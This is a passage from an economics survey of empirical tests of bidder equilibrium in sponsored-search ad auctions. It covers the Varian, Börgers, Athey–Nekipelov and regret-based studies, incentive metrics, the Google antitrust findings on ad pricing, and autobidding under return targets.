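Börgers and colleagues first looked for contradictions of these two kinds among the 71 advertisers whose average rank was in the top five. Only 21 of them, or 30%, had none. Those 21 placed about three bids each, while the other 50 placed an average of 154. An advertiser who rarely bids has few bids that could contradict each other, so even the 30% is weak evidence of equilibrium. Among all advertisers, only 14% had a contradiction, but those without one ranked 70th or lower on average, where the data give almost no lower limit on the value of a click.

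The researchers then divided each inconsistent advertiser's record into the longest stretches without a contradiction. These stretches averaged 1.34 days and 4.7 bids. Advertisers' values may have changed that often, for example between day and night, or advertisers may have made occasional mistakes.

### Do clicks lose value down the page?

Observations can be free of pairwise contradictions even when no single set of values fits them all. Börgers and colleagues therefore ran a fuller test on 1,618 observations from the consistent advertisers and stretches, using values for the top five slots. They found values that fitted 50% of the observations. The true share could be higher, because they tried a million random sets of values, and a random search can miss a solution when only a narrow range works.

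Among the observations that passed, a constant value per click fitted only 16%, or about 8% of the original 1,618. Values that fell with each lower slot fitted 98%, and values that fell by at least 5% per slot fitted 97%. The researchers conclude that advertisers are willing to pay more per click in higher slots, contrary to the standard model.

Falling values were bound to fit better than a constant one, because they leave five numbers to choose instead of one. They can also make a mistaken bid look optimal. Suppose slot 1 gets 1.5 times as many clicks as slot 2, and an advertiser pays $3 a click for slot 1 when slot 2 costs $1 a click. If clicks in both slots are worth the same to the advertiser, this choice is optimal only if each is worth at least $7. If values can fall, it is also optimal when a click is worth $4 in slot 1 and no more than $2.50 in slot 2. But the bid record would look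 the same if the advertiser valued every click at $4 and had failed to notice that moving down one slot would double its profit.

These figures come from the working paper of September 2008. In the abstract of the 2013 journal article, Börgers and colleagues again report that willingness to bid falls with position. The article's reference list adds work on quantal response equilibrium, a theory in which players make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. This addition suggests that the text was revised, so the working paper's percentages may not match those in the article. Another reason for caution is that the 2007 abstract claims a different auction rule could raise revenue from "broadband" by at least 49%, a claim the later abstracts omit.

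### Why the two studies disagree

Varian found that bids in Google's ad auctions nearly fit an equilibrium with a constant value per click, while Börgers and colleagues could explain the bids of most leading Overture advertisers for little more than a day at a time. Much of this difference arises because the two tests allow different things.

A one-day sample of separate auctions cannot reveal an advertiser whose bids are inconsistent over time. Varian's test gives each ad on each page its own value, which need not match the advertiser's value anywhere else. The advertiser in the last example would pass the test on Monday and Tuesday separately. Börgers and colleagues allow the value of a click to differ between slots. A single winning bid then always fits some set of values, so their model can fail only when an advertiser bids more than once.

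The tests also differ in how they treat small contradictions. Börgers and colleagues count any contradiction, however small, and do not report how large the contradictions were. Adjusting the four prices in the Monday and Tuesday example by an average of 4.4% would remove the contradiction, and the mean adjustment in Varian's sample was larger than that. The Overture bids might have looked much closer to equilibrium if similar adjustments had been allowed.

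Click rates are another source of error. Varian had Google's own data, but Börgers and colleagues had to use one click ratio for every advertiser and search term, and they warn that this may distort their findings. Ostrovsky and Edelman estimated that slot 2 draws 77.7% as many clicks as slot 1, which makes the ratio about 1.29 instead of 1.5. On Monday, the advertiser would then have to value a click at about $7.50, not $6, to justify choosing slot 1. If the true ratio differs between advertisers or changes from day to day, the test can show contradictions where there are none.

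Neither result settles whether the bids were locally stable. Varian's test uses stricter inequalities but relaxes them by adjusting the data, so it may accept bids that are not stable at the true values. The Overture test also compares distant slots, so some of its failures may come from bidders missing profitable moves of several slots rather than one.

### Advertisers who want a return

Both tests assume that advertisers maximize profit, but many have a target for return on investment, which is profit divided by spending. *GSP – The Cinderella of Mechanism Design* (2017) calls this the standard measure in advertising and notes that pursuing it does not maximize profit. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) gives the example of a bidder who can buy something worth $1 or something worth $10 and wants at least a dollar of profit for every dollar spent. If the smaller item is free,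 a profit-maximizing bidder takes the larger one at any price up to $9. A bidder with the target buys as much value as the target allows, so it takes the larger item at any price up to $5.

A test based on profit can give the wrong result for a bidder like this. Take the earlier case in which advertiser A values a click at $10 and gets 200 clicks an hour in slot 1 at $4 each, but could get 199 in slot 2 at $2 each. To maximize profit, A should move to slot 2. But if A wants as many clicks as possible while making at least a dollar of profit per dollar spent, it should stay in slot 1, where it makes $1.50 per dollar spent. The extra click in slot 1 costs $402, so the profit inequalities would imply that A values a click at $402 or more, and the page would still pass the test as an equilibrium.

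In *An Empirical Analysis of Return on Investment Maximization in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Auerbach, Galenson and Sundararajan (2008) looked for such advertisers in Overture's first-price records. They started from a simple strategy for an advertiser with a daily budget for several keywords. The advertiser keeps its bids in proportion to the value of a click on each keyword. If it runs out of money, it lowers all its bids by the same percentage, and if it has money left, it raises them all by the same percentage. An advertiser who bids $2 on one keyword and $1 on another may bid $3 and $1.50 the next day, but not $3 and $1.

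About half of the advertisers bid on more than one keyword and could show such a pattern. Auerbach and colleagues allowed adjustments of up to 5% and found that 65% of these advertisers kept their bids in constant proportion. The share fell from 84% of those with two keywords to 26% of those with more than 25. Many advertisers passed only because they bid almost the same amount on every keyword or every day. Among the remaining advertisers, 48% passed.

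The researchers also had daily bids from a second-price auction for 45 keywords, all names of car manufacturers. In this auction, 79% of advertisers passed, but only 37% passed after the same exclusion. That result comes from few bidders, since only 22% of the 629 advertisers varied their bids meaningfully across both keywords and days.

Passing the test does not prove that an advertiser has a return target, because an advertiser pursuing profit could also keep its bids in proportion. The test leaves out slots, so it cannot show whether any advertiser would gain by moving up or down. There is more direct evidence of return targets from Google AdX, although AdX is an exchange for display ads, not a GSP search auction. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports that Golrezaei and colleagues found in 2021 that advertisers on AdX had such targets.

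Auerbach and colleagues' clearest finding about stability is that advertisers changed their bids far less often in the second-price data than in the first-price data. In the first-price data, 71% of advertisers changed their bids on at least 80% of days. In the second-price data, 3% did, and 74% changed their bids on fewer than 20% of days. The comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the first-price figures are daily averages, which register even a brief change. Still, 70% of the second-price advertisers kept nearly the same bids throughout, compared with 20% of the first-price advertisers.

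Athey and Nekipelov stress that advertisers leave standing bids that the search engine uses in many auctions, and that an advertiser may choose a bid that does well on average. A steady bid is therefore not necessarily the best reply in any single auction.

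## Estimates that allow for uncertainty and learning

A standing bid enters every auction for its keyword until the advertiser changes it, but conditions vary from one auction to the next. The two drafts of *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions* (Athey and Nekipelov 2010, 2011) explain why. Search engines recalculate quality scores from search to search, and they keep advertisers with limited budgets out of some auctions to make those budgets last. Advertisers pause their campaigns, try out new ads and target particular groups of users. For the search phrases in the 2011 draft, the position of the most frequently shown ads had a standard deviation of about one slot.

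Raising a bid by a few cents normally changes nothing in a single auction with known rivals, but over thousands of auctions it moves the ad up a slot in some of them. Expected clicks and cost therefore rise smoothly with the bid, and small changes in the bid affect profit.

### The cost of one more click

Write Q(b) for the clicks an advertiser can expect over a week if it bids b, and C(b) for their total cost. Its profit is vQ(b) − C(b). At the best bid, a very small change neither raises nor lowers profit, which requires:

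- v = C′(b)/Q′(b).

The right-hand side is the incremental cost per click for a very small increase in the bid. Suppose that raising a bid from $2.00 to $2.10 lifts clicks from 100 to 104 and cost from $150 to $164. The average price is about $1.58 a click, but the four extra clicks cost $14, or $3.50 each. The advertiser gains from the higher bid only if it values a click at more than $3.50. If lowering the bid to $1.90 would lose four clicks and save $13, or $3.25 a click, then $2.00 is the best of the three bids for any value from $3.25 to $3.50. As the bid changes get smaller, these two limits converge.

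Each extra click costs more than the bid because moving up also raises the price of the clicks the advertiser already had. Suppose an advertiser raises its bid and overtakes a rival bidding $2.05. Searches that used to bring it ten clicks at $1.47 each now bring 14 clicks at $2.05 each, so their cost rises from $14.70 to $28.70, or $3.50 for each extra click. An advertiser that values a click at about $3.50 may therefore do best to bid only about $2. Athey and Nekipelov compare such an advertiser to a large buyer whose purchases push up the price of everything it buys.

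Uncertainty can also narrow a range of equally good bids to a single bid. Suppose B values a click at $4, A bids $10, C bids $2, and the slots draw 200 and 100 clicks. B then earns the same from any bid between $2 and $10. If the rivals' quality scores vary so that only A's bid sometimes counts for about as much as B's, B should bid Varian's break-even amount of $3. If only C's bid sometimes does, B should bid its full value of $4, as it should against Hashimoto's random bids. If both kinds of near-tie are equally common, B's best bid is about $3.33. Athey and Nekipelov prove that the whole auction has only one equilibrium under certain conditions, one of which is that the scores vary enough relative to the gaps between bids.

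A bid that no small change can improve may still be worse than a much higher or lower bid, as it was for the $20 advertiser stuck in slot 3. This cannot happen if the incremental cost rises with the bid over the whole range of bids. An advertiser that keeps making small profitable changes then reaches the best bid overall.

### Cutting bids in half

In *Online Ad Auctions*, Varian uses a large change in bid to estimate what clicks are worth. For each advertiser in a proprietary sample of auctions, he cuts the bid in half and uses the auction rules to work out where the ad would rank and what the advertiser would pay. He then predicts the ad's clicks from the average difference between slots. If the advertiser prefers its actual bid, the clicks it would lose must be worth at least as much as the money it would save.

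For example, suppose an advertiser pays $100 for 100 clicks and would pay $88 for 94 clicks if it halved its bid. The last six clicks cost it $12, so it must value a click at $2 or more, which is at least twice the average price. Adding up these minimum values across advertisers gives a lower limit on the total value of their clicks, and comparisons with higher bids give an upper limit. Varian found that total value was between 2 and 2.3 times total spending. The ratio tended to be lower on pages with every slot filled, where advertisers face more competition.

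This method requires only that the actual bid be better than a bid half as large, so it cannot show whether a small change would be more profitable. Varian avoided small cuts because they change clicks and costs so little that the ratio between the two changes is "quite noisy". He adds that halving a bid is less extreme than it sounds, since it reduces costs by only 12% on average.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with his statement that bids are on average only 25% to 30% higher than prices. An advertiser that bids $1.28 and pays $1.00 would pay at most 64 cents a click after halving its bid, so its costs would fall by at least 36%. Both averages can be right only if they weight advertisers differently. For instance, the biggest spenders may bid much further above their prices than others do.

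### What the bids on a few search phrases imply

Athey and Nekipelov used Microsoft's auction records, which include bids, quality scores, positions, prices and clicks, to estimate the incremental cost for small changes. The 2010 draft covers three valuable search phrases that together had more than 500,000 searches a week. The 2011 draft covers two, with more than 75,000. Each draft uses data from an undisclosed three-month period in the second half of the 2000s and analyses one week at a time.

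For each ad, the researchers drew many combinations of rivals and quality scores from the data. They calculated the ad's expected clicks and cost at bids slightly above and below its actual bid. They then estimated the value per click by dividing the difference in cost by the difference in clicks.

The envy-free model with known rivals did poorly on the same records. In the 2010 draft, between 47% and 71% of auctions for each phrase failed the test of rising incremental costs. In the 2011 draft, no ad had a single value that fitted all its auctions, and even within a two-hour period, only 5% did. The implied values jumped back and forth between searches while the bids mostly stayed the same. Changes in rivals and scores explain this better than changes in values.

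The model with uncertainty gave almost every ad either one value or a very narrow range. The ranges would have been wide if the bids had been on flat steps, so small changes in bids did matter on these phrases.

However, these estimates do not show that the bids were optimal. The researchers assume that no small change in an ad's bid would have raised the advertiser's profit, and they infer the ad's value from that assumption. With one bid and one unknown value per ad, they can always satisfy the assumption by setting the value equal to the incremental cost. The data could still contradict the model if a large change in the bid would raise profit at the inferred value. Both drafts report that the incremental cost rose with the bid for every ad, which would mean that no change of any size would raise profit. But the statistical test they describe rejects only an incremental cost of zero, which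 does not show that the cost rises with the bid.

| | 2010 draft | 2011 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Search phrases | 3 | 2 |
| Bid as a share of value | About two thirds in all positions | 43% to 83% on the first phrase, about two thirds on the second |
| Gain in total value from switching to VCG | About 0.5% on two phrases, 4% on the third | 2.3% and 0.6% |
| Change in revenue from switching to VCG | 6% to 8% higher on two phrases, 1.2% lower on the third | 3.4% higher and 11% lower |

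The 43% comes from the second position on one phrase, where a single advertiser with an unusually high estimated value was dominant.

The abstract of the 2011 draft puts values at two to three times the price per click, while its conclusion says they are typically 33% to 100% above it. The two statements probably weight advertisers differently. If every ad counts equally, the median ad's value was 48% above its price on one phrase and 59% on the other, which fits the conclusion. Dividing the total value of all clicks by the search engine's revenue gives ratios of 3.2 and 2.0, which are closer to the abstract. These ratios are also the ones comparable to Varian's 2 to 2.3.

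The GSP loses value because advertisers shade their bids by different proportions. Suppose two ads have equal quality scores, and their advertisers value a click at $6 and $5. If the first bids 60% of its value and the second bids 80%, the bids are $3.60 and $4, so the ads appear in the wrong order. If the top position gets 200 clicks and the second gets 100, this wastes $100 out of a possible $1,700. Under VCG, both advertisers would bid their values, and the ads would appear in the right order in every search. In the model with known rivals, the GSP's lowest envy-free bids also produce the right order, but one standing bid cannot do so for every combination of quality scores.

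Athey and Nekipelov also used values from one week to predict revenue in the next. Their model's average squared error was 0.08 on one phrase and 0.12 on the other, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the models with known rivals. But they point out that bids barely changed between the two weeks. They infer values from the first week's bids, so their model largely reproduces those bids when conditions stay the same. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict the response to a new auction rule.

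### Low regret instead of equilibrium

Some advertisers change their bids far more often. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies nine Bing accounts from one industry over a week. These accounts changed bids up to several times an hour, probably with software. An advertiser that is still learning may not have the best bid at any given moment, so the paper assumes only that the advertiser's regret over the whole week is low.

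Regret depends on the value per click, which is unknown, so the method looks for combinations of value and regret that fit the bids. For each fixed bid that the advertiser could have used all week, write ΔQ for the change in its clicks, ΔC for the change in its cost and ε for its regret. A value v fits if, for every such bid:

- vΔQ ≤ ΔC + ε.

Suppose an advertiser's changing bids brought 1,000 clicks for $1,500. One fixed bid would have brought 1,100 clicks for $1,800, so the extra 100 clicks would have cost $3.00 each. A lower fixed bid would have brought 900 clicks for $1,180, saving $3.20 on each click lost. If the advertiser had no regret, meaning that neither fixed bid would have earned it more, its value per click would have to be at most $3.00 and at least $3.20, which is impossible. If we allow $10 of regret, a value of $3.10 fits. At that value, the advertiser earned $1,600 after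 paying for its clicks, and either fixed bid would have earned $1,610.

For each listing, meaning an ad paired with a keyword, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In every account, almost 30% of listings had practically no regret or negative regret. Regret can be negative because an advertiser that adapts to changing conditions may do better than any fixed bid. Among the rest, regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40%, so a typical listing in this group earned about 20% less than it could have with one fixed bid.

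The researchers write that half of the listings seem to have reached a stable state, but their own figure of 30% does not support this. The true share could be even lower, because the method uses the value most favourable to the advertiser and so may underestimate regret. The findings also do not show how many listings were locally unstable, because the better fixed bid could be close to the actual bids or far from them.

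Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values. Advertisers shaded their bids slightly more on listings with more regret, perhaps because they were still experimenting with low bids. The 60% figure depends on the value estimates, which researchers can check against true values only in a laboratory experiment like that of Nisan and Noti.

It is still close to the other estimates. Bids average 54% to 65% of value in Varian's estimates, if his two sets of figures are comparable, and are mostly about two thirds of value in Athey and Nekipelov's. But all three methods assume that advertisers care only about profit from clicks, so they could all be wrong in the same direction if an advertiser has a different goal.

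### Predicting bids hour by hour

If an assumption about bidders is right, it should also help predict their next bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, compared several assumptions using two weeks of Bing data on 13 keywords and thousands of bidders. Microsoft's simulator supplied the clicks each bidder would have received and the prices it would have paid at 11 other bids, ranging from a tenth of its actual bid to five times as much.

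One of their models assumes that a bidder jumps each hour to whatever bid would have been best in the hour before. Another, called online gradient descent, moves the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised profit:

- new bid = old bid + step size × (vQ′(b) − C′(b)).

The expression in brackets is the gain from a slight increase in the bid, so this bidder follows the local condition directly. It raises its bid when a click is worth more than the incremental cost and lowers it when a click is worth less. The researchers estimated each bidder's value from its regret, then fitted the step size to its past bids.

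The table shows the average error in predicting a sequence of future bids, as a percentage of the actual bid. The second column covers predictions made from night-time data for days when bids were clearly higher than at night.

| Prediction method | Ordinary period | Daytime bids predicted from nights |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps towards higher profit | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Jump to the last hour's best bid | 27.4% | 19.7% |
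| Random forest using only past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |

Bidders thus behave more like cautious learners than like bidders who jump to the best reply. Much of the difference in ordinary periods may reflect how little most bids move in an hour. A model that keeps the next bid close to the last one will do well whatever the bidder is trying to achieve, as the random forest did. The daytime results are better evidence that bidders respond to profit, because information about clicks and costs was more useful than past bids when conditions changed. Noti and Syrgkanis also found that the direction and size of bid changes were positively correlated with the estimated gain from slightly raising the bid.

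But the researchers inferred that gain from smooth curves fitted through simulated points, and the nearest simulated bids were 20% above and below the actual one. They chose curves on which profit has only one peak, so a bidder that keeps taking small profitable steps cannot get stuck. The data therefore cannot show whether real advertisers face traps like the one in slot 3.

When the researchers assumed that bidders also want a certain level of visibility on the page, the median prediction error fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of bidders. (The printed formula rewards being far from the desired level, so it probably has a sign error.) The visibility model has two more parameters per bidder, but the researchers tested it on bids they had not used to fit it. If advertisers value being seen in itself, they will pay more for an extra click than the click is worth, so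 setting value equal to incremental cost overestimates the value of a click.

*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) extends the learning approach by simulating the bidders' algorithms. Its bidders use Hedge, a learning rule that gives more weight to bids that would have earned more in the past. One bid can cover many searches. To infer values, the method repeatedly adjusts an assumed distribution of values until the simulated bids match the observed ones. It recovered the right distribution in tests on artificial data. Unlike the approach of Nekipelov and colleagues, it works for any auction format, but the estimates depend on real advertisers learning much as the simulated ones do.

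### Measuring the incentive to shade

Platforms and advertisers can also study an auction's incentives without estimating anyone's value. They usually ask how much a bidder would gain by bidding untruthfully. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) measures the largest such gain by running the auction with many alternative bids.

*Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* (Colini-Baldeschi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2019) shows that one run is enough for the GSP. If no bids are tied, the most a truthful bidder could gain by changing its bid equals its envy, which is how much more it would earn with another bidder's slot at that slot's current price. When A, B and C bid truthfully for slots with 200 and 199 clicks, A's envy is $392 an hour, which it can gain by lowering its bid to take slot 2. The two amounts match because a truthful bidder can only gain by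 moving down, and a bidder who moves down pays the same price as the slot's current holder.

*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) instead looks at small changes and tests its measure on data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, set out the definition. Write U(v) for the profit of a bidder that values a click at v and bids v. With averages taken over the possible values, the metric is the limit, as α approaches zero, of:

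- (average of U((1 + α)v) − average of U((1 − α)v)) / (2α × average value of the clicks won).

The metric is 1 if truthful bidding is optimal and 0 in a first-price auction. When it is below 1, a bidder gains by scaling all its bids down slightly. Suppose the advertiser in the opening example valued a click at $2.00 and bid that amount. By cutting its bid 1%, it would lose about 0.8 clicks, worth $1.60, and save about $2.80. The gain of $1.20 is 0.6% of the $200 its clicks are worth, so the metric is about 0.4.

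This measure works only because auctions vary. In a single GSP auction with fixed and distinct bids, a slight change to a bid doesn't affect that bidder's result, so the measure equals 1 even when A could gain $392 by cutting its bid from $10 to $3. A low score does not mean that actual bids are unstable, because advertisers may already have shaded their bids to the point where no small change would increase their profit.

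Basing future reserve prices on past bids can give bidders an incentive to shade, even in an auction where truthful bidding would otherwise be optimal. Deng and colleagues study rules under which cutting all bids by 1% also cuts the next reserve price by 1%. They prove that the metric then equals 1 minus the ratio of the revenue from the reserve price to the value of what the bidder wins. If the reserve price brings in $20 on ads worth $100 to the bidder, the metric is 0.8.

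Advertisers can test for this incentive by raising or lowering their bids on part of their traffic and comparing the results. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) develops statistical tests for a single advertiser who wants to know whether truthful bidding is optimal over time. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* shows that dividing traffic at random, as in an ordinary experiment, does not work. If the seller calculates separate reserve prices for different groups of auctions, the advertiser has to change its bids for whole groups. Otherwise, raised and lowered bids enter the same calculation, and the test cannot detect how either affects the reserve price.

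## Search auctions as they run today

Google still sells search ads through a version of the GSP, but it has repeatedly changed how the auction ranks and prices ads, and software now sets many of the bids. Much of the public evidence comes from the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states brought against Google in 2020. In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the remedies and restates the findings on ad prices.

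### Price increases that advertisers missed

The court found that Google's adjustments to its auctions had raised the price of text ads for years without advertisers noticing. Google deliberately raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake each increase for the ordinary "noise" of an auction. If an advertiser's price normally moves by 10% from week to week, it will hardly notice an extra 2% a month, which compounds to 27% in a year.

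Advertisers complained that Google's pricing was a "black box", but the court accepted that they plan their bids around the auction's rules and respond when they learn of a change. However, an advertiser that doesn't know its costs have risen has no reason to reconsider its bid. So bids may hold steady only because no advertiser has noticed that another slot would be more profitable.

### Changing the ranking weights

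*Pricing in Search Advertising*, an undated set of slides from Athey's time at Harvard and Microsoft, lists the settings that a search engine can adjust, including reserve prices, the number of ads and the formula for quality scores. It also describes "squashing", in which the search engine gives less weight to how often users are likely to click on an ad. This narrows the gap between the scores of popular and unpopular ads.

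Suppose A, B and C bid $10, $4 and $2, and users click on A's ad twice as often as on the others in the same slot. A would draw 400 clicks an hour in slot 1 and 200 in slot 2. A's quality score is 2, and the others' scores are 1. The search engine then cuts A's score to 1.6, although users like the ad as much as before.

| | A's score is 2 | A's score is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A's price per click in slot 1 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
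| A's price per click in slot 2 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| A's incremental cost per click in slot 1 | $3.00 | $3.75 |
| Price per click if B took slot 1 | $20.00 | $16.00 |

Slot 1 now costs A more to keep and would cost B less to take, although no bid, rank or click count has changed. With a value of $10 a click, A still prefers slot 1. An advertiser in A's place with a value of $3.50 a click would now prefer slot 2, because its hourly earnings would fall from $600 to $400 in slot 1 but only from $500 to $450 in slot 2. So a new weight can make bids locally unstable even when advertisers and users behave as they did before.

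Better click predictions have the opposite effect. Athey considers two advertisers who bid the same amount and are equally popular overall, but appeal to different halves of the users. Say both bid $4. If the search engine cannot tell the users apart, the scores are equal, and the top ad pays $4 for each of, say, 200 clicks. If it can, it might raise the score of each user's preferred ad by 25% and lower the other's by 25%. The preferred ad then draws 250 clicks and pays $2.40 for each, while its rival would have to pay about $6.67 per click to take the slot. Users see more relevant ads, but the search engine's income from slot 1 falls from $800 to $600. Squashing the scores would recover some of that money, but would make the ads less relevant whenever it changed their order.

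### Random order and extra rivals

The court's August 2024 findings also cover randomized ordering, in which the ad with the highest score does not always get the top slot. This changes what an advertiser must bid to be sure of its place. Suppose that when the second bid is at least 80% of the first, the search engine swaps the top two ads in a fifth of searches. A, B and C again bid $10, $4 and $2, this time with equal quality scores and slots that draw 200 and 100 clicks.

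Under the ordinary GSP, any bid by A above $4 wins slot 1 at $4 a click. With random swaps, a bid of $4.50 wins it in only four fifths of searches. If A pays $2 a click whenever it lands in slot 2, its profit falls from $1,200 an hour to $1,120. A has to bid more than $5 to get the full $1,200. It now needs a lead of 25% over B to keep slot 1, instead of a cent, so shading its bid is riskier. B can reach slot 1 in some searches by bidding $8, without outbidding A. Whether this is profitable depends on the price B is charged after a swap.

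A third change came in 2014, when Google stopped letting advertisers restrict their ads to searches that matched a keyword exactly or with minor grammatical variations. The court found that the resulting auctions had more bidders and higher prices, and that Google could ignore advertisers' preferences because it faced so little competition.

An extra bidder can lower or raise the cost of moving up, depending on where it ranks. If D joins A, B and C with a bid of $3, slot 2 costs $300 an hour instead of $200, while slot 1 still costs $800. The incremental cost of slot 1 falls from $6 a click to $5. If D bids $6 instead, it takes slot 2 and pays B's bid of $4 a click, and A's price rises to $6 a click. Slot 1 now costs $1,200 an hour and slot 2 costs $400, so the incremental cost rises to $8 a click. A reserve price of $3 would have the same effect as D's $3 bid. Athey reports that reserve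 prices set the price of a substantial share of clicks.

The plaintiffs asked the court to restore exact matching. A Google vice president testified that automated bidding had largely removed the need for it. The plaintiffs' marketing expert replied that keywords determine which searches an ad enters, while automated bidding only sets the bid. The court sided with Google, partly because the plaintiffs had offered little evidence that advertisers still needed the option.

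### Software that buys unprofitable clicks

With automated bidding, an advertiser sets a budget or a target return, and software chooses the bid for each auction. It bases the bid on predictions of how likely a click is to lead to a sale and how much that sale would be worth. In the usual model, the software tries to maximize the total value of the clicks it buys without spending more than they are worth, or more than a stricter target allows.

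Because the limit applies to total spending, profit on one keyword can offset losses on another. In the following example, an advertiser values every click at $4. It has slot 1 on the first keyword and can choose between two slots on the second.

| Keyword and slot | Clicks | Price per click | Total cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First keyword, slot 1 | 100 | $2 | $200 | $400 |
| Second keyword, slot 2 | 100 | $3 | $300 | $400 |
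| Second keyword, slot 1 | 150 | $4 | $600 | $600 |

Moving up on the second keyword brings 50 more clicks for $300, or $6 each. A bidder that maximizes profit would stay in slot 2, because moving up would reduce its profit by $100. The software takes slot 1, which raises total value from $800 to $1,000 and total cost from $500 to $800, still within the limit. This move would count as a mistake under the usual condition for local stability, although the software is doing what the advertiser asked.

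For such a bidder, the local condition is different: incremental cost is the same multiple of value on every keyword, provided the software can adjust its bids finely enough. Suppose an extra dollar's worth of clicks costs $1.40 on one keyword and $1.60 on another. The software could move spending from the second to the first and get more value at the same total cost, and it will keep doing so until the multiples are equal. When the limit on spending is a break-even return target, the shared multiple is above 1. When the only limit is a budget, the multiple can be above or below 1, and a tight budget may force the software to pass up profitable clicks.

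The software usually scales all of an advertiser's bids by one multiplier, so it may be unable to move a single ad up one slot. Raising the multiplier by 5% could lift the ad on three keywords, leave it in place on 50 others and use up the return needed to keep a slot elsewhere. Testing whether the advertiser would gain from a small change would require changing the multiplier and adding up the results across all these auctions.

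### A target for each auction

Stability is simpler when an advertiser buys as much value as its target allows in each auction separately. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* includes a proof that the GSP gives this advertiser no reason to shade its bid below the most it is willing to pay. If a click is worth v and the advertiser wants a profit of γ dollars for each dollar spent, that amount is:

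- v/(1 + γ).

An advertiser that values a click at $10 and wants a dollar of profit per dollar spent should therefore bid $5. That bid wins the highest slot available for $5 a click or less. A lower bid could only reduce its clicks. A higher bid would change its slot only if it displaced someone bidding more than $5, and the advertiser would then pay more than $5 a click.

These bids are also locally stable whenever higher slots draw more clicks. A bidder who moved up would pay more for a click than it is worth, and even a small loss of clicks is enough to deter moving down. For example, if A, B and C each require only that a click cost no more than it is worth, their truthful bids are stable even when the two slots draw 200 and 199 clicks.

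The $20 advertiser is also no longer stuck in slot 3. If it cares only about getting more clicks at $20 or less, moving to slot 2 is already an improvement, and the next step takes it to slot 1.

### One retailer with several products

In shopping auctions, one retailer can win several slots with different products. Dütting and colleagues analyse a pricing rule for this case that they say Google and other major platforms use. Each ad pays the highest bid below it from a different advertiser, so an advertiser's own ads do not set each other's prices. That bid may not be the next one on the page, or even one that wins a slot.

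*GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one retailer fills both slots with products on which it bids $10 and $8. Two rivals bid $7 and $6 and get no slot. If the slots draw 100 and 50 clicks, the retailer pays $7 for each of 150 clicks, or $1,050. If the losing rival that bid $7 lowers its bid to $5, users see the same ads, but the other rival's bid sets both prices at $6 and the retailer pays $900. The price for moving one slot also depends on who owns the neighbouring ads, which the standard inequalities do not account for.

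Dütting and colleagues prove that when every retailer uses one multiplier for all its products and requires only that its total cost not exceed its total value, every equilibrium produces at least half of the best possible total value. They show that total value plus the search engine's revenue is at least as high as the best possible total value, because any valuable product that misses out on a slot makes the winners pay more. Revenue cannot exceed total value, because no retailer pays more than its clicks are worth, so twice the total value is at least the best possible.

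This guarantee depends on the single multiplier. Suppose slot 1 gets 100 clicks and slot 2 gets one. An advertiser that values a click at 10 cents bids $20 and takes slot 1, while a rival that values a click at $10 bids nothing and gets slot 2. Neither pays anything. The rival would have to pay $2,000 to take slot 1, for clicks worth $1,000 to it, so it stays in slot 2. The total value is $20, compared with about $1,000 if the two swapped places. In the model, a multiplier is never below 1, so the rival would have to bid at least $10. Slot 1 would then cost the first advertiser at least $1,000 for clicks worth $10, which breaks its limit.

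The example relies on the rival bidding nothing even though a bid of $10 would do it no harm, so it may matter less in practice. But Dütting and colleagues also note earlier work showing that the GSP can lose almost all of the possible value when bidding is not uniform. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) studies this problem for advertisers whose spending limit covers many auctions, each with its own values and click rates.

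Hansen and colleagues show that such an equilibrium is hard to find even in a single auction where every product gets a slot and all slots draw the same number of clicks. The order of the ads then doesn't affect total value, so the difficulty comes entirely from the payments. Some equilibria also require irrational multipliers.

Huang and colleagues give algorithms that find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time when either the number of advertisers or the number of slots is fixed. But when the number of advertisers is fixed, the bound on running time is the number of products raised to a power that grows with the cube of the number of advertisers, which seems too slow to run for each search.

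Real bidding software can adjust its multiplier as results come in, without calculating an equilibrium. Dütting and colleagues cite research showing that such adjustments may never settle, even where an equilibrium exists. All these results are theorems about models, so they do not show how often automated bids settle in real search auctions or how much value those auctions lose.

### Agencies with competing clients

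An advertiser may also leave its bidding to an agency that works for its rivals too. If A and B managed their own bids, they would have to agree before B cut its bid from $3 to $2.01 to save A money, but an agency that works for both controls both bids.

If A and B were two products from one retailer, the rule against self-pricing would have almost the same effect automatically. A would pay C's bid of $2 a click, or $400 an hour, whatever the retailer bid for B. The agency's clients are separate advertisers, so the rule presumably does not cover them, and the agency can still gain by lowering B's bid.

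In a 2021 study, Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti looked for this effect in nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They grouped keywords into markets with machine learning and used mergers and acquisitions among agencies to isolate the effect of concentration. They estimated that the average rise in concentration associated with those deals reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. This fits the theory that agencies soften competition between their clients, but the estimate covers revenue across markets and does not show how often an agency lowered one client's bid to help another.

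### Missing information

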